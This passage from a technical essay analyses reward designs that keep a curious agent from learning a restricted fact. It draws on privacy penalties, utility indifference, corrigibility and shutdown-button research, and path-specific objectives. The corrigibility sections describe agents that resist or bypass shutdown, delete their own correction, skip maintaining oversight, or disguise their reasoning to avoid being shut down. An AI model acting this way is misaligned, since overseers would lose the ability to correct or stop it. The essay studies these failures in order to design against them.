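Privacy researchers have added a deduction for secret information to reinforcement learning, though for a different purpose. Cundy and Ermon (2020), in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, penalise the mutual information between an agent's action and a sensitive variable. In their simplest test, a virtual assistant connects its owner to websites through one of four mirrors. The mirror that matches the owner's internet address gives a reward of 1 per step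 and the others give 0.5, so the assistant's choices reveal the address. The assistant can also use a step to buy a virtual private network (VPN), after which every mirror gives 0.9.

Without the penalty, the assistant used the matching mirror for all ten steps, and its actions revealed 1.38 of a possible 1.39 nats of information about the address (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With the penalty, it bought the VPN immediately and then used the same mirror whatever the address was. The information fell to 0.0047 nats, and the total reward fell from 10 to 8.1. Another method, which protects privacy by adding noise, did worse on both measures at its highest noise level, with 0.11 nats and a reward of 7.5.

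The assistant already knew the address, since it was one of its inputs. The penalty limits what an observer can infer from the agent's actions, not what the agent believes. In the two-bit example, an agent could choose Read R, see the answer and then choose Wait forever. It makes the same choices whether R is 0 or 1, so an observer learns nothing about R from its actions and the penalty is zero. The agent still knows R, and an ordinary curiosity bonus would have rewarded it for finding out.

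The main penalty also applies to each action separately. An agent with a memory could flip a coin to choose its first action, then repeat that action if R is 0 and do the opposite if R is 1. Each action alone is independent of R, but the pair reveals it, so this penalty has the same flaw as the memoryless reward.

Another version by Cundy and Ermon comes closer to what a curiosity reward needs. It penalises the information about the secret in the whole run, including everything non-sensitive that the agent observed. If the agent sees nothing else, an observer of the run would have the same record as the agent, so the penalty covers what the agent itself knows about the secret.

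Most later work still assumes an outside observer. Taherisadr, Stavroulakis and Elmalaki (2023), in *adaPARL*, protect people in a smart home and a virtual classroom from an eavesdropper who sees the system's actions. Their penalty applies only above a limit that adapts to each person. In the smart home it reduced the leak by 23 per cent on average, and in the classroom it cut the leak to 44 per cent before usefulness had dropped by 15 per cent. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) keeps an observer uncertain about a secret final state, and finds that a policy with memory can do this better than one without. Enami and Kashima (2025), in *On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems*, derive conditions under which the best controller doesn't react to the system's state at all, and so discloses nothing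 its sensors have recorded.

Two papers limit information before it reaches the agent. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026) studies learners that may receive data only through a privacy mechanism, which caps the mutual information between the secret and what it releases. *Minim* (2026) trains a filter for agents that operate software. The filter edits the screen description before the agent sees it, keeping as much information as possible about the right action while capping what gets through about sensitive details the task doesn't need. Both withhold data to limit what the agent can learn, which is closer to barring access than to correcting the reward. An agent behind such a filter would still earn its full curiosity bonus for any restricted detail that got through.

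### Estimating how much an observation reveals

I(R;O|h) can be calculated exactly in the example with two bits, but a robot with a camera has to estimate it, usually by training a predictor to guess R from the agent's record. The predictor's average logarithmic loss can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty about R, so subtracting that loss from the initial uncertainty gives a lower bound on the information the record reveals about R.

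A lower bound is unsuitable here because it can make the deduction too small. Suppose the predictor is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence from each input. Given P and the XOR, it cannot predict R better than chance, since neither input alone gives any evidence about R. The estimated leak is zero although the true leak is one bit, so the agent earns a full bit for Read XOR after Read P. A better predictor would fix this case, but training the agent amounts to a search for observations on which the predictor fails, because those earn more reward.

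In a task from Cundy and Ermon, an agent had to hide one coordinate of a moving particle. Their predictor assumed a bell-shaped distribution, and by that measure the leak fell to zero. An estimate without the assumption showed the leak rising again later in the run.

Their whole-run penalty may have had the same problem. In a delivery task where a secret bit strongly affects a customer's starting location, the reported information about the bit in the run fell from about 0.45 to about 0.35. Under the published settings, the starting location alone should give at least 0.42 nats whatever the agent does, so the lower figure is probably an underestimate.

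*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies a penalty of this kind to chains of language models. It estimates the leak with a method called MINE, in which a network f learns to give high scores to genuine pairs of output and secret and low scores to shuffled ones. The estimate is

E[f] over genuine pairs − ln E[eᶠ] over shuffled pairs

When the averages are exact, every choice of f gives an estimate at or below the true value. Training adjusts f to raise the estimate and the models to lower it. A fall in the estimate can therefore mean either that the leak has shrunk or that f has become worse at detecting it.

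Designers who want assurance need an upper bound. One is available if the world model can say how likely each observation is for each value of R. Let m(o) be any guess at the overall distribution of observations. Then

I(R;O|h) ≤ average over R of KL(p(o|R,h) ‖ m(o))

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. For Read XOR after Read P, a guess of even odds gives exactly one bit, which is correct. A poor guess of 90 to 10 gives 1.74 bits, and the reward for Read XOR becomes −0.74. So a loose upper bound produces aversion where a loose lower bound produces a leak. The bound also misses any connection that the world model lacks, such as the one between tremors and the vials.

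A guarantee that needed only data would be better, but McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on such guarantees. If a method computes a lower bound from N samples, where N is at least 50, and the bound is correct at least 99 per cent of the time for every possible distribution, then with a probability of at least 96 per cent the bound will be no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats. A million samples can therefore certify at most about 33 nats, or 47 bits, however much information there is. This limit matters when the restricted region is the size of a laboratory manual, but hardly at all when it is a single bit.

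Their theorem concerns lower bounds on the size of a leak, while a designer wants an upper bound. Samples alone can't establish a useful one either, for a reason not given in the paper. Suppose R is a fair bit and each observation is a long string that never repeats in the data. R may be unrelated to the string, or some arbitrary rule may compute R from it. With no repeats, the data look the same in both cases, so an upper bound that is safe for every rule has to be about one bit. An encrypted file presents this problem in practice. Any useful guarantee has to assume something about how observations depend on R or what the agent can compute.

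McAllester and Stratos recommend a different estimator, which trains two predictors and subtracts one loss from the other. With 128 samples per training step and a true value of 106 nats, it gave 104, while MINE gave 35 and a popular contrastive method gave 4.85. But its estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true information. On pairs of news articles shuffled at random, where the true information is about zero, it gave −2.38 bits. Deducting that estimate would raise the agent's reward by 2.38 bits for an observation unrelated to R, which is more than the total information in R if R is a single bit.

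Each of these penalties also needs an estimator of R, and training one requires examples where R is known. Cundy and Ermon train theirs on samples of the secret. For the drug trial, the designers could keep the real list secret and train the estimator on simulated trials with random assignments. The trained estimator would infer R from the robot's records, so the designers would have to keep it away from the robot. If the robot and the estimator shared a neural network, training the estimator would also teach the robot to infer R.

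Cundy and Ermon score each action by how much it raises the predictor's probability for the true value of the secret. Deducting that score would break the earlier rule that a curiosity reward must never depend on the true value of R. Suppose a hint raises the predictor's probability that R is 1 from 50 to 90 per cent. The deduction would be 0.85 bits if R is 1 and −2.32 bits if R is 0. Designers should instead deduct the drop in the predictor's uncertainty, which is 0.53 bits in both cases.

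## Compensating the agent so that restricted knowledge changes nothing

Deducting restricted bits works only for a bonus measured in bits, and it leaves the agent a reason to read R whenever R helps it earn some other bonus. Designers can instead leave the bonus unchanged and add or subtract reward to cancel the difference that learning R would otherwise make to the agent's total. If learning R would gain the agent 2, it loses 2 at the moment it learns R. This idea, called utility indifference, comes from research on AI systems that people may need to switch off.

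### Explosives and a quantum measurement

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a hypothetical AI whose goals nobody fully understands. A person with a detonator is ready to destroy the AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI could get around this by first taking control of the explosives or the person. But if it valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection, it would have no reason to do so.

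To get this result, let u be the AI's utility function and X an event with two outcomes, where X = 1 sets off the explosives. Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to X. Let U₁ be their average utility when X = 1 and U₀ their average utility when X = 0. In every world where X = 1, replace u with

v = u − U₁ + U₀

and leave the other worlds as they were. If the AI expects 10 when the explosives stay quiet and 2 when they go off, the correction adds 8 to every world where they go off. The two averages are now equal, so the AI gains nothing by changing the odds of X. It still prefers the better explosions to the worse ones, because they all get the same 8. Nobody has to understand u to make the change.

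Armstrong wants X to be something like a quantum measurement, partly so that its probability stays fixed. The calculation could also fail if the AI became certain beforehand that X would be 1, because U₀ would then be an average over impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero.

### Four corrections for the wristband robot

The concert robot described earlier earns 0.99 per customer by giving everyone a wristband and 0.50 by being honest. In the full example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, half of the customers are adults, and looks indicate age correctly two times in three. An honest robot judges by looks, so it misjudges one customer in three. The inspector checks one customer in a hundred, so the robot loses a point with probability 1/300. Half of the customers get a wristband and buy a drink, so the robot earns 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300 per customer on average. A robot that gives everyone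 a wristband is caught with probability 1/200, and then loses both a point and a sale, so it earns 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100.

One remedy is the policy counterfactual. It replaces the event "the customer has a wristband" with Y, "the customer would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID". The reward at the bar is then

R = I_Y R₀ + (1 − I_Y) R₁

where I_Y is the probability of Y given what the robot has seen, R₀ gives a point for each drink served and R₁ takes a point away. Checking everyone would be a bad policy, with an expected reward of −1 per customer, because each check costs a point. But the robot only has to work out what would have happened under that policy. The answer depends on the customer's age, which extra wristbands don't change.

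The causal counterfactual lets the real wristband decide who gets a drink. It counts drinks only for customers the inspector happens to check:

R = I_Y₀ R₀ + I_Y₁ R₁

Here Y₀ means that the inspector checks the customer and finds a valid ID, and Y₁ means that the inspector checks and finds none. The robot can't influence either event. After a check, only adults have wristbands, so at the bar the robot does best by serving whoever wears one. The method fails if the robot finds out that a customer went unchecked, because serving that customer a drink then has no effect on its reward.

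Effective disbelief makes an agent act as if some event Z could never happen. The agent gets a constant c whenever Z happens and its normal reward otherwise:

R′ = c I_Z + (1 − I_Z) R

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that if the agent can't influence Z, it behaves exactly like an agent that is certain Z is impossible. If Z is "the inspector doesn't check", the robot treats every customer as one who will face a check.

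A corrective reward smooths a change from one reward R to another, R′, at a time t. Just after t, the agent receives

C = V*(R) − V(R′)

where V*(R) is the most it could have expected under the old reward and V(R′) is what it now expects under the new one. Until t, the agent does whatever is best for R, and after t whatever is best for R′. For the robot, R is the reward for its work at the door and R′ the reward for serving drinks. The correction cancels the value of the drinks. By the paper's figures, honesty then averages −1/300 per customer and giving everyone a wristband averages −1/200, so honesty wins.

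The blog post *Proper value learning through indifference* explains that the compensation for a change should equal the difference in value the change makes. Its example is a donor who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and considers Oxfam a tenth as good. If somebody else gives the malaria charity £9, the donor loses nothing by switching to Oxfam.

None of these works discusses curiosity. The applications to curiosity below, with their arithmetic, are derived from the published formulas.

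### Lifting a restriction

The two counterfactual methods help when a restriction can end. Suppose the doctors in the drug trial unseal the list if a patient has a severe reaction, and the robot earns its ordinary bonus for reading the list from then on. The robot then has a reason to report severe reactions. With a policy counterfactual, the restriction would lift only to the extent that the doctors would have unsealed the list if the robot had simply run its assays. This removes the incentive, but the designers need a good model of the doctors. The robot may also still earn nothing for reading the list after the doctors have unsealed it.

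The causal counterfactual would let the actual unsealing decide. This would require the hospital to have some trials in which an outside board settles the question regardless of what the robot does. The robot must always consider it possible that its own trial is one of them.

### A fixed payment for learning R

Effective disbelief looks like the easiest method to apply. Give the agent a total intrinsic reward of c for any run in which it learns R, and its ordinary information-gain bonus for any other run. In the two-bit example, the most it can earn without learning R is 1, by reading either P or the XOR but not both. What it does depends on c:

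| c | Best run | If R will appear unless the agent pays 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Read P, then avoid R | Pays to prevent it |
| 1 | Tie | Lets it appear |
| 1.5 | Learn R | Lets it appear |

The theorem about effective disbelief doesn't apply here, because the agent can choose to learn R. Suppose instead that Read R and Read XOR were unavailable, and a coin tossed in another room decided whether R's display lit up. Then c could take any value, since every policy would receive it half the time.

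Setting c to exactly 1 doesn't solve the problem. If there is a second permitted bit to discover, the best return without R rises to 2 and the agent avoids R. If the displays for P and the XOR both break, the best return without R falls to 0 and the agent reads R. An agent that hasn't yet learned during training that reading P is rewarded gets 0 for waiting and 1 for reading R. Once an agent has learned R, its total return is fixed, so it has no remaining incentive to learn P.

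Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove the same pattern for an agent with a shutdown button and a fixed reward for shutting down when someone presses it. The agent will give up other reward to stop the programmers pressing the button if the fixed reward is too low, and to get the button pressed if it is too high. In the second case, the agent might do harm on purpose to make them press it. *Corrigibility*, their paper, adds that a slightly wrong fixed reward can be good enough when the agent would lose a lot of reward by interfering. In the two-bit example, if the agent loses 0.2 reward by either reading R or preventing its appearance, any c between 0.8 and 1.2 gives it no reason to do either. That range narrows as the agent finds methods that lose less reward.

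*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a more general theorem by Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions about its preferences, an agent that prefers the outcome with a button press to the outcome without one, or the reverse, will press the button or prevent the press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Designers could reject that assumption and penalise tampering, but for curiosity this would mean penalising the agent for looking at R, which would make it averse to looking rather than indifferent.

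### Paying the difference at the right moment

A corrective reward replaces the constant with an amount calculated for each occasion. When an observation reveals R, the agent receives

C = V₀ − (b + V₁)

where b is the bonus for that observation and V₁ is the intrinsic return the agent expects afterwards. V₀ is the return it would have expected from the same point if the observation had been blank and R had stayed hidden. The three amounts b, V₁ and C add up to V₀, so learning R leaves the agent's expected total where it was.

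In the last row of the next table, R is also the code to a cabinet containing another permitted bit, Q. Guessing the code would reveal R as well, so the best return without learning R is still 1.

| Already read | Action that reveals R | b | V₁ | V₀ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Read R | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| P | Read R or Read XOR | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| XOR | Read P or Read R | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
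| Nothing, with cabinet | Read R | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |

The corrective reward gives the same result as subtracting the bits about R in every row except the last, the cabinet. There, under the subtracted reward, the agent earns nothing for reading R but then earns a bit for Q, so it reads R. The corrective reward deducts that bit in advance. The agent can still collect Q once it knows the code, but it had no reason to learn the code.

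Of the three quantities, designers know only b exactly. V₁ is an ordinary forecast of future reward, which they can compare with the reward the agent later receives. V₀ describes something that didn't happen, so no record of the run contains it. Designers would have to stage runs in which the restricted display stays blank to estimate it. An agent that always reads R produces no such runs by itself, which is a practical version of Armstrong's division by zero.

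The compensation has to come immediately. If designers waited until the end of the run and deducted what the agent had actually earned since learning R, every later action would lead to the same total, and the agent would have no reason to look at P. Late compensation also counts for less when rewards are discounted. At a discount factor of 0.9, a deduction of 1 bit that arrives ten steps late removes only 0.35 bits, so the agent keeps the other 0.65.

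The agent often learns R gradually. Suppose the designers count R as revealed when the agent becomes 95 per cent sure of it. A hint that takes the agent from even odds to 90 per cent then escapes the correction and earns 0.53 bits, so the designers need to calculate C for every observation that shifts the odds. They also need to blank only the restricted part of an observation. If a screen shows P and R together and P appears nowhere else, a V₀ based on an entirely blank screen would cancel the reward for P too.

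Despite these difficulties, the method works with any bonus, because it compares total rewards rather than bits. It also makes up for time the agent spends without a bonus in masked states, because V₀ − V₁ tracks the reward it could have collected elsewhere. With a count bonus, though, designers must correct the reward for every view of the restricted screen, including repeat views that teach the agent nothing new about R.

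Sometimes the learning algorithm makes a correction unnecessary. Suppose the operators take the controls whenever the robot approaches the cupboard and steer it away. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare two standard algorithms in such a case. Q-learning estimates an action's value from the best action available next, whether or not the agent takes it, so the operators' intervention doesn't lower its estimates. Sarsa uses the action that really came next. It needs a correction of

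αγ[Q(s′,a) − Q(s′,a′)]

where α is the learning rate, a is the action the agent would have chosen in the next state s′, and a′ is the operators' choice. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia-style article on the subject, cautions against relying on this for more advanced systems. Q-learning passes the test because it can't represent an interruption at all, and an agent with a good understanding of its situation could.

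### Learning R after bad luck

An easy way to estimate V₀ would be to average the returns from past runs in which R stayed hidden. This gives the agent a strange incentive, which Soares and colleagues describe for a shutdown button. Their agent gets a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected reward is 5 if it only watches. It can also build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average reward without a press is 10. The correction also gives the agent 10 when the button is pressed, which raises its expected reward from 5 to 10.

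For a curious agent, we can replace the coin with a crate that contains ten permitted bits half of the time and is otherwise empty. If the agent reads R whenever the crate is empty, R stays hidden only in the runs with a full crate. The average for those runs is 10, so the agent also collects 10 in the other runs by reading R. The correction therefore trains the agent to read R whenever it finds the crate empty.

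Calculating V₀ from the agent's own history up to the revelation fixes this case. The agent has already seen that the crate is empty, so V₀ is 0 and it gains nothing by reading R. Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward depends on the history in this way. But the problem returns if the bad news and the restricted fact arrive in one observation. For example, the agent could set up a program that opens the crate and, if it is empty, returns the restricted list along with that result.

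Soares and colleagues suggest using counterfactual reasoning. The agent would ask what would happen if something from outside kept the button unpressed, rather than what is likely given that nobody has pressed it. Arbital describes a proposal like this by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, which cuts the link between the button and its causes inside the agent's calculation. The article suggests that such an agent could end up assigning a very low probability to the world it is actually in. It also describes a simpler scheme that gives the pressed case a fixed weight of 25 per cent and the unpressed case 75 per cent. An agent using this scheme would buy a lottery ticket, commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and behave as if it had a 75 per cent chance of winning.

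### Routes around the correction

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tests a naive form of indifference on small decision problems. The agent's reward for shutting down equals the reward it would expect once it had reached the state where the button works. This makes the agent indifferent to shutdown in that state, but doesn't affect whether it goes there. If the agent can bypass the state, it does so when bypassing brings slightly more reward, and then nobody can shut it down. When bypassing brings slightly less, the agent enters the state and lets people shut it down.

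Carey then considers paying the agent whatever it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether. This produces an exact tie, so the agent's choice is undefined. Letting a human break ties doesn't help much, because the agent would have to defer in every state where its actions could change the odds of a shutdown, which would leave it hardly any autonomy.

The tie matters less with curiosity, because indifference allows the agent either to read R or to leave it unread. It also doesn't matter if the robot avoids the cupboard because there is a new poster in another corridor. The danger is a route that leads to R without triggering the correction, such as asking the pharmacist when only seeing the list triggers it. As before, the remedy is to base the correction on the agent's beliefs about R, including the connections in the inference closure.

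Errors in V₀ give the agent a reason to seek or avoid R even when the compensation arrives on time. If designers overestimate V₀ by 0.3, the agent gains 0.3 by learning R. If they underestimate it by 0.3, the agent will give up as much as 0.3 in reward to avoid learning R. The constant c was an extreme case, an estimate that never changes. Errors that average zero still create an incentive to learn R, because training steers the agent towards the largest overestimate, as it does towards states that a mask's recogniser misses. If there are 20 ways to learn R, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest overestimate will be about 0.19 on average.

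More data can shrink these errors. The routes the agent uses most produce the most data, so V₁ should become accurate on those routes, but V₀ won't unless the designers also keep blanking displays there.

### Nothing protects the correction

An indifferent agent has no reason to keep its own correction working. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that an agent could delete C without expecting to gain or lose any reward. Soares and colleagues prove that their agent won't make even a small sacrifice to ensure it can still be shut down. For example, if it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site, it won't spend even a moment making the machinery stop when someone presses the shutdown button.

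The minus sign in the correction explains why. Suppose an agent can save a little effort now by doing something that will make its sensors break if it ever learns R. In the two-bit example, V₁ would fall from 1 to 0 and C would rise from −1 to 0, so the agent's total would stay at 1. The correction fully compensates the agent for anything that happens after it learns R, including the designers losing control. A robot that writes a search program to help with its work would likewise have no reason to give that program the same correction. *Learning values versus indifference*, another blog post, states that for agents that learn their values from people, indifference removes the incentive to preserve the learning process along with the incentive to manipulate it.

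Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest cancelling slightly less than the whole return, which they expect to make the correction more stable. For curiosity this would mean

C = V₀ − (1 − ε)(b + V₁)

with a small ε. At 0.05, an agent that reads R at the start of the two-bit example ends up with 1.1 instead of 1. It would therefore pay up to 0.1 to learn R, so the repair brings back some of the curiosity that the correction was meant to remove.

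For most agents in training today, a simpler answer to the objection is to protect the correction with access control, since a separate program computes the reward and the agent can't edit it. This doesn't work for an agent that writes its own training code or starts other agents. In his original paper, Armstrong thought a self-improving AI would probably keep the correction as it rewrote its utility function, but warned that this isn't automatic.

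A commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* objected that an indifferent AI would also let a saboteur change its values. The reply was that the AI gets compensation only for changes made in ways the designers have specified, so it would resist any other change. This defence depends on those ways being specified correctly.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks the agent's goals strictly instead of balancing them. A working off switch ranks above the task, so no amount of task reward can make up for losing the switch. Designers could rank an intact correction above curiosity in the same way. Soares and colleagues had already warned that an agent that puts preserving shutdown above everything else might spend a great deal of effort checking and rechecking that it could still be shut down.

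### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from a different question. Suppose an agent could refuse any change to its goal at no cost. How much would it expect to earn from each action if it did refuse? The new reward is that amount, whether or not the agent refuses, plus a small bonus δ for accepting:

R_C = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ × (1 if the agent accepts, 0 if not)

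Here Q is the return under the old goal. The agent maximises R_C one step at a time, so it has no incentive to keep its goal for later steps. Accepting a new goal can't reduce its reward, and δ breaks the tie that concerned Carey.

Hudson proves that, under stated conditions, the agent does as well on the original goal as an uncorrected agent until a request for a change arrives. This contrasts with Thorstad's argument that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance. Hudson's experiments are small and cover gridworlds and language models that receive the new goal only through their prompts. In the language models, the new goal made disguising their reasoning to avoid a shutdown much less likely. Hudson also notes that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage an agent from blocking changes if it loses nothing by blocking them.

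A version for curiosity would let the agent blank out restricted content without penalty. Its reward for any action would be the return it could expect with the content blanked, whether or not it used the option. Reading R would then earn no extra reward, however useful R was. A bonus δ for blanking would make the agent choose to blank R when it was otherwise indifferent, but would also make it slightly averse to R. The option requires a filter that reliably recognises restricted content. Designers who had one could leave it on all the time, unless the agent sometimes needed R for its task.

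## Cutting the reward that flows through restricted beliefs

Once an agent has read the XOR, it can work out P from R's display, so a reward for information about P alone also rewards it for reading R. Reading R changes the agent's belief about R, which changes its belief about P, which earns the reward. Designers who can draw this chain of effects can try to cut it at the belief about R and keep the rest of the reward.

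### Reading incentives off a diagram

A causal influence diagram has nodes for a decision, for the quantities involved and for utility, which the agent maximises. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly affects the second. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and has to decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects test results both directly and through attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but the decision doesn't affect who falls ill.

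The lecturer has what Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call an instrumental control incentive over attendance. An agent has such an incentive over a variable X if, under every optimal policy, there is some other decision d for which

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

Here U is the agent's utility, and U(X_d) is the utility it would get if X behaved as though the agent had chosen d while everything else responded to the agent's actual choice. In other words, the agent's utility depends on how its decision affects X.

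Designers can test for this without knowing any numbers. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to utility. Such a path runs through attendance but not through illness, so no choice of numbers can create an instrumental control incentive over illness. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is.

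Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect clicks partly by changing the user's opinions, so the system may gain by making those opinions more predictable. They instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions has no effect on the reward.

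*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it identifies the incentives an agent already has. The repair to the recommender changes those incentives, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn the repair into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*.

### Scoring actions as if the variable had not moved

The method is for variables that the paper calls delicate: it is hard to write a reward for them, and a deliberate attempt to influence them could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. For each decision, the program does the following:

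1. Take the variable Z that the designers have marked as delicate.
2. Take a baseline, which is something harmless the agent could do instead.
3. Work out Z̄, the values that Z would have had under the baseline.
4. Simulate each available action and what follows, with Z held at Z̄ throughout, and add up the reward.
5. Choose the action with the highest total.

This total is the path-specific objective, which includes every effect of the action except those that pass through Z. The agent then acts in the real world, where Z may change, and repeats the calculation from the new situation.

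Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get Z̄. The most principled is a policy baseline, which simulates what a trusted policy would have done to Z, much as a policy counterfactual does for an event. If that is too difficult, designers can use a rule for how Z usually develops or hold Z at its current value. In every case, Z̄ must not depend on the action being scored, even indirectly, because that dependence would restore the path the designers meant to cut.

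### Barging past a person

In the paper's first experiment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way always works but earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by then. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path. The agent can clear the path by pushing the person into a river, which earns no reward in itself.

The delicate variable is the person's position, which the program holds at its current value. While the person is on the path, the program scores every plan as if the person will stay there. Pushing the person and then taking the short way scores zero, so the agent takes the long way. The table also shows what each agent would earn if the reward included a penalty of 11 for pushing.

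| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pushes, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10 per cent chance of a random action | Usually takes the long way | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row sometimes pushes the person by accident. It then takes the short way, because the person is now in the river. So the method removes the reward for changing the delicate variable but doesn't make an agent ignore it. The penalty alone would have worked in a world this simple, but Farquhar and colleagues want a method for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty.

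### Recommendations that still change the user

The other experiment uses a simulated recommender from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and the recommender receives a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click come back more often, and users become more interested in whatever they are shown. Every ten steps, the program replaces the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful ones, which favours those that have made their users predictable.

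The researchers marked users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate because they saw nothing wrong with winning users back through good service. They applied the correction to the score used to choose which recommenders to copy. Across 100 runs with different random seeds, preferences drifted more slowly with any of the three kinds of baseline than without a correction. A policy baseline that recommended articles at random did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy fell only slightly, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

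The correction removed the recommender's incentive to change preferences, but they still drifted. An accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, and in this simulation that makes them like it more. Even recommending articles at random caused some drift.

### Freezing the belief about R

Farquhar and colleagues do not discuss curiosity, and the application below is derived from their definitions. The delicate variable is q, the agent's probability that R is 1. The baseline is Wait, and the reward is the drop in the agent's uncertainty about P. In the two-bit example, a program can work out the agent's belief about P from three rules:

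- If the agent has read P, it is certain of the value it saw.
- If it has read the XOR but not P, the probability that P is 1 is q when the display showed 0, and 1 − q when it showed 1.
- Otherwise the probability is 1/2.

Suppose the agent has read the XOR and seen a 0. Since q is 1/2, it is still one bit uncertain about P. If it now reads R and sees a 1, q rises to 1 and it becomes certain that P is 1, which would ordinarily earn it one bit. The path-specific calculation resets q to 1/2, the value it would have had after Wait. The second rule then gives a probability of 1/2 that P is 1, as before, so Read R earns nothing. Read P would still earn one bit, because the first rule doesn't use q.

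The next table compares this reward with the one for information about P alone. The last column uses Read R as the baseline instead of Wait. For that column, the program does the whole calculation as if the agent already knew R, and averages over R's two possible values.

| Already read | Next action | Information about P alone | Baseline Wait | Baseline Read R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Read P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
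| Nothing | Read R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | Read XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR | Read P | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | Read R | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R, by accident | Read XOR | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Using Wait as the baseline changes only the row where the agent would have read R to learn P. In the bottom row, the agent already knows R and waiting wouldn't make it forget, so it earns the full bit for the XOR, just as the agent in the barging experiment takes the short way after an accident.

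The last column matches the subtracted reward, which is the total minus the bits about R. The subtracted reward is therefore equivalent to a path-specific reward whose baseline is already conditioned on R.

Outside the two-bit example, q can change even if the robot only waits. Suppose the pharmacist in the drug trial will announce at noon which vial holds the drug. With a policy baseline of waiting, q changes at noon whatever the robot does, so the robot can earn credit in the morning for plans that rely on the announcement. If the designers instead hold q at its current value, those plans earn nothing until noon has passed.

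### Beliefs have no natural order

The three rules treat the belief about R as an input to the belief about P. A Bayesian agent instead holds a joint belief, with one probability for each of the four combinations of P and R, and every observation updates all four at once. A diagram of this process has an arrow from the observation to the joint belief, and separate arrows from there to the belief about P and the belief about R. Only the belief about P has an arrow to the reward.

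In that diagram, no path to the reward runs through the belief about R. By the graphical test, the agent has no incentive to control that belief, and freezing it changes nothing. Yet after reading the XOR, the agent still earns a full bit for reading R. Whether the same agent passes the test depends on how someone drew its beliefs, which is a serious weakness in this application. In the lecture example, attendance does in fact come before test results, but designers choose the order of two beliefs, and the cut has an effect only if they put R first.

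Even then, Bayes' rule doesn't settle every case. Suppose the XOR shows 0 and the agent then reads P and sees a 1, so R must also be 1. The frozen belief still gives R = 0 a probability of 1/2, but the agent has ruled that case out, so calculating the probability of P given R = 0 means dividing zero by zero. To avoid this, the designers had to add by hand the rule that P's own display always counts.

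A larger world model would need a similar decision for every observation that bears on both permitted and restricted facts. Farquhar and colleagues list the difficulty of defining the graph among the main obstacles to using their method, even when the variables are in the external environment.

### Plans with more than one step

The table scores each action separately. Adding those scores up over a run would again give the agent a reason to seek or avoid R. Suppose P's display is broken. The agent could read R for 0 and then the XOR for 1, since q has changed by then. The total of 1 gives it a reason to start by reading R. Now suppose P's display works and the agent has already read the XOR. Reading P earns 1, but reading R and then P earns nothing, because the agent already knows P by the time it reads it. The agent would therefore give up some other reward to avoid reading R.

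The path-specific objective avoids both by holding q at its baseline for the whole plan. When the agent is deciding whether to read R, the program scores every later step as if q were still 1/2. Reading the XOR afterwards earns 0 in the first situation, and reading P earns 1 in the second, so reading R makes no difference to the reward in either.

Once the agent has read R, however, its next decision starts from the new q, and reading the XOR is worth 1. The same observation therefore has two values, depending on which decision the program is scoring. Standard reinforcement learning records one reward for each step and adds up the rewards, so it can't represent both values. The designers would need a separate simulated total for each decision.

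In general, they can't get that total from experiments. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, explain why with AZT, an AIDS drug that in their example can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients received antibiotics as though they had never taken AZT. Pneumonia affects survival directly and through the antibiotics. To isolate the effect, researchers would need a patient's pneumonia to affect survival directly as if the patient had taken AZT, but to affect the antibiotics as if the patient hadn't, and no patient can be in both conditions.

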